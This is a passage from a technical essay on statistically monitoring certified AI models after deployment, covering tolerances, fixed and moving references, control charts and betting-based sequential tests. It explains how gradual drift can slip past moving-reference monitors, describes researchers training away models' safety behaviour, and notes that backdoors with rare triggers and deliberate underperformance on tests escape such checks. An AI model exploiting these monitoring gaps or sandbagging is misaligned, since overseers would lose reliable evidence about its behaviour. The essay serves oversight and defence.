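The certifier can also base the tolerance on the spread among configurations it already accepts. Richter and colleagues measured a distance of 0.0038 between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, and used it as the tolerance for toxicity. A version trained to refuse less was 0.076 away. The reasoning is that if both settings are acceptable, a change no larger than the gap between them should be acceptable too. This gives a usable number where no estimate of harm exists, but the number is only as sound as the decision to accept both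 settings, which people may have made without considering safety.

Tolerances sometimes come from what a test can resolve. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a tolerance of two points when comparing accuracy, partly because its paired tests could not detect a smaller difference. This is a poor basis for a certificate's tolerance. EMA says that when a trial of feasible size cannot rule out a meaningful loss, the company should admit this and not pick an "arbitrary achievable margin". Resolution does still limit what a certifier can promise. Proving that a model with a rate of 1% is below 1.2% would take about 22,000 prompts, and if the true rate itself varies by 0.2 points from week to week, no number of prompts would make that tolerance workable.

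Critics object that all such numbers are arbitrary. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that drug companies found M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively" defined, and that FDA's final guidance did not redefine it. EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, wanted to drop M2 and require only M1. The critics are right that risk does not jump at the threshold, since a model at 1.99% is about as dangerous as one at 2.01%. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) also notes that a model that barely passes a test may still be slightly worse than before.

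A certifier that states no tolerance still applies one. If it raises an alarm whenever a score differs significantly from the 1% reference, its sample size sets the tolerance. The alarm starts at about 1.7% with 1,000 prompts and at about 1.06% with 100,000, so a larger testing budget would make the certificate stricter. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had stated a margin in advance, so readers could not tell what "equivalent" meant. A stated tolerance of one point may be wrong, but people can argue with it and change it.

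### Fixed and moving references

A certifier can compare each new result with the version it originally certified or with a more recent one. Feng and colleagues simulated both policies for updates to medical AI, with a margin of five percentage points. In one simulation, each update slightly worsened either sensitivity (the share of sick patients detected) or specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared), alternating between them, and improved the other by half as much. Comparing each update with the last approved version let both measures fall from 79% to about 72%, even though each step passed. Medical statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. Comparing with the original version kept both measures at 78%.

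A fixed reference failed in a different simulation, where the original model scored only 70% and later versions improved before some got worse again. Almost any update was acceptable compared with the original, so that policy ended at 75%, while comparing updates with the last approved version ended at 80%. Feng and colleagues found that requiring an update to be acceptable against every version approved so far prevented both failures. This rule adopted good updates more slowly and worked poorly when the models' relative merits kept changing. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) gives a similar caution about statistical guarantees that assume the data always come from the same distribution.

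Even a rule that accepts only apparent improvements can let performance slip. *TAME* (2026) tested loops that repeatedly edit a prompt and deploy the edits that score better. In seven of ten runs, the loop at some point deployed a prompt that scored over 0.02 lower than an earlier one. When the rule required a gain of at least one standard error, this happened in none of the ten runs, and the final gain was about the same with a third as many edits. The test used small samples and a strong starting prompt to provoke such errors, so the seven-in-ten rate should not be taken as typical.

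The same choice arises when a monitored system changes without distinct updates. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five AI agents that answered questions from their own stores of facts and learned from one another. Of 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10 had answers that changed over time, like the weather. Agents that could not replace old answers fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that could replace them did much better, so the agents had to change their behavior to do the job properly.

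Helm and colleagues condensed the agents' answers at each step into a single number. Their monitor raised an alarm when this number was too many standard deviations from its average over a reference period. When they fixed the reference at steps 100 to 300, the number drifted away from that average and set off repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. When they kept updating the reference to the latest 200 steps, the alarm limits moved as the agents changed, and most of the false alarms disappeared.

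The researchers then made one agent start giving a useless stock reply. The monitor, using a moving reference, detected the change at once when it was abrupt. When the change was gradual, the limits moved with it, and the monitor raised few alarms even as the other agents' accuracy settled at a lower level.

Helm and colleagues prove that a moving reference of length *w* can reveal a single lasting shift for only *w* steps. Suppose a certifier compares each week's score with the average of the previous eight weeks, and the failure rate jumps from 1% to 3% in week 20. The rise stands out at first, but each week another 3% score enters the average. By week 28 all eight scores come from after the jump, so the chance of an alarm is back to the ordinary false-alarm rate, even though the model still fails three times as often as when it was certified.

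Helm and colleagues conclude that fixed references flag legitimate learning while moving references let slow harmful change through. Their proof for moving references assumes that normal scores are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, which they acknowledge was not true of their simulation. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no monitor can avoid both problems.

The tradeoff is probably milder for a certificate than for their agents. Their fixed limits were based on how much early scores varied, so any lasting change was likely to cross them. With a 2% ceiling on harmful compliance, a model can't fail because of learning that doesn't affect that behavior. Someone could still slowly make a model worse while keeping it under 2%, but the certificate permits any rate below 2% anyway. The tradeoff is harder for properties whose right answers change. For example, a model that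 never changed would eventually fail a test of accuracy on current medical guidelines.

### A fixed outer limit with formal resets

A certifier can combine the two kinds of reference by keeping the 2% ceiling and the 1% reference fixed while also comparing each week with the average of the previous eight. A jump from 0.5% to 1.5% might then prompt an immediate retest, even though it breaches no fixed limit. The eight-week average never replaces the certified reference, so slow drift still shows up against the original 1%.

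The reference should change only when the certifier formally recertifies the model, as Eide and Holt propose for robots. They treat the certified state as a region of acceptable behavior and measure how far outside it the system has moved. If the surroundings have changed beyond what the certificate covers, they call for recertification or a revised scope rather than a sanction, because the reference may be out of date while the system is working as before. They also require the new test to include any confirmed failure that led to the recertification. They have no data on how well this would work. Based on simulations, Feng and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which experts carry out a full review every couple of years and an automatic rule handles updates in between.

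Formally resetting the reference does not prevent gradual decline if the limit moves with it. Suppose the only rule is that a model may be up to one percentage point worse than its reference. A model that has drifted from 1% to 1.8% could be recertified there and drift to 2.6%, and if it were recertified again, it could go as high as 3.6%. The limit therefore has to stay at 2% through every recertification, unless the certifier openly argues that more harm has become acceptable.

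## Control charts and how often they raise false alarms

A reference of 1% and a limit of 2% do not determine which weekly counts should trigger an alarm. Factories faced the same problem with the output of their machines and addressed it with statistical process control. Its main tool is the control chart, which plots one measurement over time with limits that show how far it normally varies.

### Common and special causes

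In 1931 the American engineer Walter Shewhart divided the causes of variation into two kinds. Common causes are part of the process and act all the time, while special causes are unusual disruptions. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with an eleven-year-old boy who recorded his school bus's arrival time for about five weeks. The bus came 19 minutes after eight on average, and traffic, weather and boarding at earlier stops made it a few minutes earlier or later. On two mornings it came 27.5 and 28 minutes after eight, just above the chart's upper limit of 27.4. The boy had noted a broken door opener on one morning and a new driver on the other.

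For a certifier, random variation in sampling and serving is a common cause, and an update or a routing fault is a special cause. If the certifier demands a fix every time common causes produce a bad week, the provider will keep changing a model that had nothing wrong with it, and any of those changes may introduce real drift. The statistician W. Edwards Deming called such needless adjustment "tampering".

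Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) apply the distinction to medical AI in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*. A model that forecasts blood pressure will always make some errors, which are acceptable if they match the manufacturer's specification, for example within 5 mmHg 95% of the time. New hospital guidelines for treating low blood pressure would change how medication relates to future blood pressure, and the resulting extra errors would have a special cause.

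### The Shewhart chart

To set up a Shewhart chart, the certifier first collects a baseline, usually at least 25 batches, and calculates the average and the limits. It investigates any batch outside the limits, removes those whose cause it has found and can prevent, and calculates again until no unexplained batches remain. Then it freezes the limits and plots each new batch against them. For a failure rate with reference *p*₀ and *n* prompts a week, the limits are

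*p*₀ ± 3√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

With a reference of 1% and 1,000 prompts, the upper limit is 1.94%, or 19.4 failures, so 20 failures trigger an alarm. The 17 failures in week 9 do not. (Only a week with no failures at all would fall below the lower limit, and at a true rate of 1% that happens about once in 23,000 weeks.)

The average run length is the average number of weeks before an alarm. When weeks are independent and the true rate is constant, it is 1 divided by the weekly chance of an alarm. A normal distribution has 0.135% of its area more than three standard deviations above the mean, which would mean one false alarm in about 740 weeks. But counts of rare failures are skewed to the right, so very high counts are more common than the normal distribution predicts. The exact binomial chance of 20 or more failures at a true rate of 1% is 0.33%, which gives an average run length of 304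 weeks. A certifier that relied on the normal approximation would get more than twice as many false alarms as it planned for.

Although false alarms come 304 weeks apart on average, a model that stays at 1% has a 16% chance of one in its first year. A certifier watching 100 such models should expect about 17 false alarms a year.

At a true rate of 2%, the 53% weekly chance of an alarm means an average delay of 1.9 weeks. At 1.5%, the weekly chance is only 12% and the average delay is about eight weeks. The chart evaluates each week's data separately, so evidence from a month of moderately bad weeks does not accumulate.

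These figures assume that the reference rate is correct. If the certifier measured 1% at certification but the true rate was already 1.2%, the chance of 20 failures in a week is 2.1%, and false alarms occur about once a year. The same problem arises when the certifier estimates the spread from data. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from the same textbook, the usual estimate from 25 small batches is too low half the time, which makes the limits too narrow. The certifier can compensate by widening them slightly. In the chapter's example with 100 baseline measurements, raising the multiplier on one chart from 2.94 to 3.38 makes it 90% certain that the average run length reaches its target, and slows detection only slightly.

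### Charts that add up earlier weeks

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far each result exceeds a chosen level. If *x* is this week's count of failures, the total is

*C*(new) = max(0, *C*(old) + *x* − *K*),

and the chart raises an alarm when *C* reaches a threshold *H*. The level *K* normally lies halfway between the reference and the rate that the certifier wants to find quickly. Resetting negative totals to zero stops a run of good weeks from building up credit that could hide a later rise.

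Suppose *K* = 13, halfway between 10 and 16 failures, and *H* = 9. The first eight weeks bring 9, 12, 7, 10, 13, 8, 11 and 10 failures. None exceeds 13, so the total stays at zero. The true rate then rises to 1.5%, and weeks 9 to 12 bring 17, 14, 16 and 15 failures. The total rises to 4, 5, 8 and then 10, which is above *H* and triggers the alarm in week 12, although no single week has reached 20 failures.

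The total also helps with the investigation. It was last zero in week 8, so the change probably began in week 9. Dividing the total by the four weeks since week 8 and adding *K* gives an estimate of the new level: 13 + 10/4 = 15.5 failures a week, or 1.55%.

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, reaches a similar result by a different route. Each week the certifier calculates

*z*(new) = *λx* + (1 − *λ*)*z*(old),

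where *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest result. An alarm follows when *z* is more than *Lσ*√(*λ*/(2 − *λ*)) from the reference, where *σ* is the standard deviation of one week's count and *L* sets the width. (In the first few weeks the limits are narrower.) With *λ* = 0.2 and *L* = 2.938, the upper limit is 13.1 failures. On the series above, the average stands at 10.1 in week 8, then rises to 11.5, 12.0, 12.8 and 13.2, so this chart also raises its alarm in week 12.

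The textbook compares the charts on normally distributed data after a sudden, lasting shift. The table gives the average number of measurements before an alarm.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | EWMA, *λ* = 0.4 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 58 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 13 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The Shewhart chart and this EWMA have the same average run length when nothing has changed, so their detection speeds can be compared fairly. The EWMA detects a shift of one standard deviation more than three times as fast, and the Shewhart chart is faster only for very large shifts. An EWMA with *λ* = 0.2 behaves almost exactly like the CUSUM.

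In the running example, a rise to 1.5% is a shift of about 1.6 standard deviations, and a rise to 2% is a shift of about 3.2. Failures come in whole numbers, so a CUSUM with *K* = 13 cannot exactly match the Shewhart chart's average run length of 304 weeks. With *H* = 9, its average run length at a true rate of 1% is about 400 weeks, so it raises fewer false alarms. It still detects a rise to 1.5% in about 4.9 weeks, while the Shewhart chart takes 8.1. At 2% both take 1.9 weeks, and at 3% both nearly always raise an alarm in the first week. The CUSUM is the better choice for weekly tests of this size.

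CUSUM also has an advantage when drift is slow. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends it for medical images because methods that compare one window of data with another tend to miss small, gradual shifts.

A CUSUM can also start with a handicap, meaning a total above zero. After repairing a machine, a factory may set the total to half the threshold in case the repair has failed. In the textbook's example, this cuts the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 measurements to 6.4, while the average run length without a shift falls only from 465 to 430. A certifier could do the same after a provider reports that it has fixed a fault.

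### What extra rules cost

Before these charts were common, engineers at Western Electric made Shewhart's chart more sensitive by adding rules about runs of points. SQC Online's *Western Electric Company (WECO) Rules* lists three, which raise an alarm when two of the last three points fall between two and three standard deviations from the center line, when four of the last five fall between one and three, or when eight in a row fall on the same side. In the series above, one standard deviation over the reference is 13.1 failures. Weeks 9 to 12 all exceed it, so the four-of-five rule also raises an alarm in week 12.

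But each additional rule makes false alarms more frequent. Eight tosses of a fair coin all land the same way once in 128 tries, and a chart that runs for years contains many stretches of eight weeks. The software company Analyse-it reports that adding three more tests to the three-sigma limit cuts the average run length from the usual 370 observations to 91.75. With weekly tests, that means a false alarm every 21 months on average instead of every seven years.

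Analyse-it prefers to keep the single three-sigma rule for large shifts and to run an EWMA or CUSUM chart beside it for small ones. Adding the second chart also increases false alarms. In the running example, the two charts together would raise one every 170 to 300 weeks on average, depending on how often they go off in the same week. The certifier should calculate the false-alarm rate for the whole set of rules it uses, and should not add a rule after seeing a suspicious pattern. Here, a run of bad weeks is used only as evidence that the model's failure rate has changed. Whether repetition also makes a failure more serious is a separate question.

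### When the weeks are not alike

The standard limits assume that scores vary only because of independent sampling error. With the harmless 0.2-point variation between weeks described earlier, the chance of 20 failures rises from 0.33% to about 1.1%, and false alarms occur about every 90 weeks instead of every 304.

Variation that lasts several weeks is worse. A high week then tends to follow another high week, a pattern statisticians call autocorrelation. Both the CUSUM and the run rules wrongly count each such week as independent evidence. Autocorrelation can also distort the limits. When a certifier has one score per week, a common method estimates the standard deviation from the differences between neighboring scores. If neighboring scores have a correlation of 0.5, those differences are so small that the method finds only 71% of the true standard deviation. Limits meant to lie at three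 standard deviations then lie at 2.1, and about one normal score in 30 falls outside them, instead of one in 370.

Daily cycles can also mislead a certifier. Shewhart's method groups measurements taken close together, on the theory that only common causes act within a group. If a certifier sends each batch within one hour and sets its limits from the spread inside those batches, a harmless daily rhythm of the kind that Tschisgale and Wulff reported for GPT-4o will look like a special cause. If it always tests at the same quiet hour, it will never measure the model's behavior at busy hours.

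Spreading each batch over the whole week, as Tschisgale and Wulff recommend, avoids both problems but doesn't account for longer cycles. For those, a certifier can model the expected value of each observation from the known sources of variation and chart the residuals (the differences between the observed and expected values), as Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest. A certifier who knows that scores rise every December would then raise an alarm only if they rose more than usual.

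Residuals can hide drift if the model of expected scores adjusts too much to recent scores. Suppose the certifier predicts that each week's score will be halfway between the reference and last week's score. If the true rate jumps by one percentage point and stays there, the first residual includes the full point, but later ones average only half a point because the prediction has also risen by half a point.

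The certifier can also measure the spread directly from repeated runs of a model that it has good reason to think is unchanged. If weekly scores vary by 0.37 percentage points instead of the theoretical 0.31, the upper limit rises to 2.12%, and an alarm requires 22 failures. This restores a tolerable false-alarm rate, but it lowers the weekly chance of an alarm at a true failure rate of 2% from 53% to about 36%. Balancing the sampling times causes no comparable loss of detection, so the certifier should do that first.

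Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, warns that a deployed model's outputs are normally dependent on one another, because users adapt to its answers and earlier turns shape later ones. This matters most for monitoring live conversations. A certifier can avoid much of this dependence by drawing fresh prompts from a hidden pool and sending each in a new session, but results can still be correlated when prompts run on the same server or at the same time.

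### Control charts on clinical AI

The little published experience with control charts on deployed machine learning comes mostly from hospitals. A scoping review, *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (2024), calls the evidence on monitoring methods sparse and heterogeneous.

Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, followed a model that predicts whether an emergency patient's blood culture will show bacteria. It ran unseen by doctors at Amsterdam UMC from October 2021 to September 2022 and covered 3,035 patient visits. Each month the researchers charted three measures of performance, including the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with a positive culture above a random patient with a negative one. The AUC averaged 0.78, with monthly values between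 0.68 and 0.86. All three measures stayed within their limits, even though the share of patients admitted to hospital went outside its own, probably because COVID-19 rules were changing.

Schinkel and colleagues conclude that their model is robust, but their study is better evidence that monthly charts are easy to run. Their chart had only twelve points and could have missed a large drop in performance. Each month had about 250 visits and 34 positive cultures, which by a standard formula gives the AUC a sampling error of about 0.05. The AUC for a single month would have had to fall from 0.78 to about 0.63 to cross a three-sigma limit.

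More recent work uses CUSUM charts that allow for differences between patients. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested two commercial products that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays. From baseline cases they estimated the probability *p* that a product would report each finding in a patient of a given age and sex. Each scan then changed the total by

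*y* ln *R* − ln(1 − *p* + *Rp*),

where *y* is 1 if the product reported the finding and 0 if it didn't, and *R* is the change in the odds to look for, here a doubling or a halving. The same formula would suit a certifier whose prompts differ in difficulty. With *R* = 2, compliance with a request that had a 1% chance of succeeding adds 0.68 to the total, while compliance with one that had a 50% chance adds only 0.29. A week of unusually hard prompts would then do less to set off the alarm.

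Luis and colleagues simulated 5,000 stable series for each finding and chose limits that gave each chart about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole study. The charts gave four signals on 898 scans from one British hospital trust. One product began to report one finding more often and two other findings less often, and the other product began to report one finding more often.

These signals may well be due to chance. Neither vendor updated its product during the study, and at 5% per chart, chance produces about one signal for every 20 charts. Each finding on each product had two charts, and Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for this. A certifier that tracks many properties has the same problem. Ten independent Shewhart charts, each with an average run length of 304 weeks, together raise a false alarm about every 31 weeks.

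Nobody could check the charts from the study's second site afterwards, because the system had deleted the raw monitoring data after 30 days. A certifier that may have to defend an alarm to a provider's lawyers would need to keep its records much longer.

A control chart can also miss changes because it tracks only a score chosen in advance. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a narrow measure is sensitive to the change it was designed to detect but may miss others, while a broad one covers more kinds of change but detects each more slowly. On three datasets, including one from a clinical AI scribe, monitors that updated their measure as data arrived detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level.

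Feng, Phillips and colleagues recommend that hospitals create units for AI quality, in which clinicians, statisticians and computing staff choose the charts and investigate alarms together. They suggest Shewhart charts for isolated errors and CUSUM or EWMA charts for lasting shifts in an average. They also caution that factories have more uniform data than hospitals and more control over how they collect it. A certifier is closer to a factory in this respect, because it chooses its own prompts and can grade the answers the same day, whereas a hospital may wait a long time to learn a patient's outcome.

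### What an alarm leaves open

A chart can show that a rate has probably changed, but not why. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes CUSUM charts of how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge that grades another clinical system. Disagreement might rise because the judge has drifted, the system it grades has drifted, or the patients are different, so an alarm should prompt a review of all three. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) makes a similar point about charts of radiology reports, which can shift because a hospital has hired a new radiologist or changed its template.

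A certifier that regrades stored answers every week can chart those results beside the failure rate. If both charts move, a change in the grader is the first explanation to check. Dolin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, similarly propose separate tests for a change in the data and a loss of performance, since either can occur without the other.

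Control limits also don't show whether a change is acceptable, because they are based on how much the process varies. Acceptability is defined by a specification limit, which is based on what the users of the process need, and the textbook warns against drawing both kinds of limit on one chart. In the running example, the control limit (1.94%) is close to the specification limit (2%) only because the certifier happens to send 1,000 prompts a week.

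The CUSUM with *K* = 13 detects a rise to 1.5% in about five weeks, but the certificate allows 1.5%, so the alarm is false under the certificate's terms. Such a chart is suitable for deciding when to look more closely, but not as direct grounds for a sanction.

The certifier can build the tolerance into the chart by raising *K* to 17.5, halfway between 15 and 20 failures. The total then tends to shrink as long as the true failure rate is below 1.75%. By a standard approximation, a threshold of 13.5 gives one false alarm in roughly 300 weeks for a model that stays at 1.5%. However, this chart takes about six weeks to detect a rise to 2%, compared with two for the more sensitive one.

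## Sequential tests that allow continuous checking

A control chart will eventually raise a false alarm on a sound model. That is tolerable if an alarm only leads to a retest, but revoking a certificate requires evidence that stays reliable however often the certifier checks the scores.

### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

Like the rule of revoking at 17 failures, an ordinary 5% test becomes unreliable when the certifier repeats it. If the certifier tests a fresh batch every week, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Pooling all the data so far lowers that chance to about one in three for a two-sided 5% test, because each week's test shares most of its data with the one before, but the chance keeps rising after the first year. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that any fixed-sample test repeated on an endless stream of data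 will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the model never changes.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) monitored a language model used as a grader by running a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window after every new observation, which Li describes as standard industry practice. On streams of 1,200 items in which nothing changed, the test raised a false alarm 75% of the time for graded chatbot answers and 67% of the time for graded summaries. A betting-based test of the kind described below raised one 3% of the time on the same data.

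One repair is to divide the 5% among all the tests the certifier will ever run. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) consider giving test number *i* a share of 6/(π²*i*²), since these shares add up to one. But by the 52nd week, the certifier would be testing at a level of about 0.001%. The correction keeps false alarms rare, but it loses power because it doesn't account for how much evidence the tests share.

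### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published a better method, the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two stated possibilities and updates the comparison after every observation. Suppose the certifier wants to know whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 2%. The certifier keeps a running total of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better 2% explains the results than 1% does. Each failure adds ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.693, and each pass adds ln(0.98/0.99), or −0.0102, so it takes about 68 passes to offset one failure.

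The certifier stops when the total reaches one of two boundaries. For a false-alarm chance *α* and a miss chance *β*, Wald's boundaries are

ln((1 − *β*)/*α*) and ln(*β*/(1 − *α*)).

With *α* = 1% and *β* = 10%, the upper and lower thresholds for the log-likelihood ratio are 4.50 and −2.29. Seven failures in the first 41 prompts would be enough to conclude that the failure rate is 2%, and 226 passes in a row would be enough to conclude that it is 1%.

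If the true rate is 2%, the total rises by an average of 0.0039 per prompt. Its average final value is 0.9 × 4.50 − 0.1 × 2.29 = 3.82, so the test needs an average of about 3.82/0.0039 = 980 prompts. The actual average is slightly higher, roughly 1,000, because the last failure usually carries the total past the boundary. If the true rate is 1%, the test needs about 710 prompts on average. A fixed-size test with the same two error probabilities needs about 1,700 prompts by the usual normal approximation and about 1,800 by an exact count. A run of Wald's test can take longer than the fixed-size test, but most are much shorter.

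Despite this saving, the test is unreliable for some models that meet the certificate's terms. If a model's true rate is 1.5%, which lies between the two hypotheses, its total barely rises or falls, so the test takes about 1,500 prompts on average and concludes in favor of 2% about four times in ten. To protect every model within the limit, the certifier has to set the lower hypothesis at the limit itself and test, say, 2% against 3%.

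Wald's test also ends once it has cleared the model. A certifier that then starts another one takes a fresh 1% risk each time. At 1,000 prompts a week, a model that stays at 1% would finish a test about every five days and get a false alarm every year and a half or so. (The CUSUM chart works much like an endless series of such tests.)

Podkopaev and Ramdas add that Wald's test requires known probability distributions. It can still be used for a pass-or-fail property with randomly drawn prompts, where only the rate is unknown, but not for toxicity scores, whose distribution nobody can specify in advance.

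### Testing by betting

A newer family of tests removes both restrictions. Picture a bettor who starts with one unit of money and bets, prompt by prompt, that the model fails more often than the certificate allows. For a limit of 2%, each prompt multiplies the bettor's wealth by

1 + *λ*(*x* − 0.02),

where *x* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and *λ* is the size of the bet. The bettor can change *λ* at any time in light of past results, but must fix it before seeing the next one. If the chance of a failure is 2% or less, the multiplier averages at most 1 whatever the bet, so wealth cannot grow on average under the null hypothesis. Statisticians call a wealth record with this property an e-process.

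A bettor who grows rich anyway has produced evidence against the null hypothesis. Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, quantifies that evidence. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that wealth *ever* reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. If a bettor who stops at 100 had more than a 1% chance of getting there, the bettor's average final wealth would exceed the starting wealth of 1, which is impossible in a game with no favorable bets. The certifier can therefore check after every prompt, for years, and reject the null hypothesis when wealth reaches 100, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 1%.

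With *λ* = 0.51, a failure multiplies wealth by 1.5 and a pass by 0.99. Suppose the certifier runs 1,000 prompts a week for four weeks and records 24, 31, 27 and 29 failures. Wealth falls to 0.76 after the first week, then climbs to 10.5, 27.7 and 167 over the next three. It passes 100 in the fourth week, so the certifier can conclude that the failure rate exceeds 2%.

These two multipliers are the likelihood ratios for 3% against 2%, so the bettor is running Wald's test without its lower boundary. The betting form also lets the bettor adjust the bet and doesn't require the failure rate to be the same every week. The guarantee holds as long as the chance of each failure, given everything that came before, is at most 2%, so week-to-week variation below that limit, which caused problems for the control charts, cannot inflate false alarms.

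Strong evidence takes time to collect when a model is only slightly over the limit. At a true rate of 3%, this bettor needs about two weeks to reach 100. At 2.5%, even a bettor who knew the rate and bet accordingly would need about eight weeks.

The same idea gives a running estimate. For every possible failure rate, a separate bettor bets that that rate is wrong. The rates whose bettors have not yet multiplied their starting money by 20 form a 95% confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true rate with a probability of at least 95%. An ordinary confidence interval has this reliability only at a sample size fixed beforehand, but it is narrower. After 40 failures in 4,000 prompts, an ordinary 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 1.4%. A simple confidence sequence, in which each bettor spreads its money evenly over all alternative rates, runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%.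 This is still below the limit, so the certifier could state that the model complies.

*Where Did the Update Go?* uses a sequential test whose null hypothesis is that an update changes too much behavior outside its declared area. It issues a certificate only when the evidence rejects that hypothesis. Such an update then passes with a probability of at most *α*, however often the operator checks the results. This version suits a certifier that requires proof of compliance instead of waiting for proof of a breach.

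### A betting test for language models

Richter and colleagues applied betting to the certifier's problem in a paper at the ICLR conference in 2025. Their test sends each prompt to the certified version and the current one and scores both answers between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the distance *D* between the two distributions of scores is no larger than a tolerance *ε*. Each prompt multiplies wealth by

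(1 + *φ*(*b*) − *φ*(*b*′)) / exp(*ε*),

where *b* is the certified version's score, *b*′ is the current version's score and *φ* is a small neural network. The network learns from earlier prompts to give high values to scores typical of the certified version and low values to scores typical of the current one. If the versions differ, it gets better at telling them apart and wealth grows.

Dividing by exp(*ε*) allows for the tolerance. If *D* is at most *ε*, the average of the numerator is at most 1 + *ε*, which never exceeds exp(*ε*), so wealth cannot grow on average. Each division reduces wealth only slightly, but the effect compounds. With *ε* = 0.0038, wealth is divided by about 4 million over 4,000 prompts, and only a difference larger than the tolerance can offset that reduction.

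To see whether the test detects damage, Richter and colleagues trained away the safety behavior of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B with 50,000 examples of unsafe answers. They saved ten checkpoints of each model during training and compared each checkpoint with the original model 48 times, using up to 2,000 prompts, a tolerance of zero and an *α* of 5%. The test detected even the least changed checkpoints in almost 80% of runs. Detecting larger changes took fewer prompts, often a few hundred.

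They also gave five copies of Llama 3 ordinary training on unrelated tasks. All five became more toxic on average. The worst, which was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, ended up further from the original than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. With the smallest tolerance and 4,000 prompts, the test flagged all five copies in every run. As the tolerance approached a copy's real distance from the original, the test flagged that copy less often, as it should.

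To measure the false alarm rate, the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The rate stayed below 5% throughout. They also compared each of the ten damaged Llama checkpoints with itself, and the rate was 8% for one checkpoint and zero for the other nine. The tolerance version did slightly worse in places. For one copy, 3 of 24 runs raised an alarm at two tolerances that should have been wide enough to prevent it, though the researchers had only an estimate of the copy's true distance.

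Their comparison with an ordinary test is less convincing than it looks, and Li's 75% better illustrates the danger of repeated testing. They repeated a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every 25 prompts, with 24 runs for each of three models. It raised four false alarms (8.3% of runs for two models and none for the third), while the betting test raised one (4.2% of runs for one model). An ordinary test repeated up to 160 times should raise far more false alarms than that. It probably didn't because both sets of answers came from the same prompts, which made them more alike than independent samples would be.

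For toxicity, Richter and colleagues based their tolerance of 0.0038 on two acceptable sampling settings. For translation, they used the distance between the model's answers to plain prompts and its answers to prompts that included worked examples. This gave a tolerance of 0.0072, with which the test easily detected Aya 23's better translations.

The translation method failed on larger models. Worked examples helped Llama 3 70B much more, so the same rule produced a tolerance of 0.0604, over eight times as large. The larger Aya model scored 0.123 on translation against 0.079 for Llama with plain prompts, yet the test detected no difference in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. A model that is very sensitive to its prompt would in effect get a looser certificate. The distance is also hard to estimate. For two of the damaged checkpoints, the estimate kept rising until the researchers had used all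 their prompts. A certifier using this method therefore has to fix the sample size as well as the tolerance.

The researchers acknowledge that the test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only on a rare trigger, because random prompts will seldom contain the trigger. They also note that the test needs a function to score the behavior, and nobody has a dependable one for deception or for deliberate underperformance on tests. Noise in the scores is a smaller problem, since when the researchers added random errors to the toxicity scores, detection took longer but eventually reached the same rate.

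The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are tiny by today's standards. The false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on the model, but the detection rates do. Those rates were measured on damage that shifted toxicity broadly, and it would be harder to detect a current model's compliance with harmful requests rising from 1% to 2%. The test also needs answers from the certified version. If the provider is going to retire that version, the certifier can collect and store answers at certification. A year of weekly tests with 1,000 prompts each would require 52,000 stored answers.

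Later work addresses some of these weaknesses. Li's test checks whether the grader has drifted by having it regrade answers from a stored set of 200 that people have already graded, one for every five new items. A second bettor bets that the gap between the grader's grades and the human grades has changed. When Li replaced one Gemini grader with a newer one, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With only 50 stored answers, regraded a quarter as often, a harsher grader usually set off the alarm for the monitored system first, and the test wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers. A certifier that checks its grader too little could therefore punish providers for the grader's drift.

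### Harmful and benign shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should respond only to harmful shifts, which Richter and colleagues' distance cannot tell from improvements. They first choose a measure of loss, such as the error rate. Their null hypothesis is that the average loss in use exceeds the average loss at the start by no more than a tolerance. Their test raises an alarm when

*L* > *U* + *ε*,

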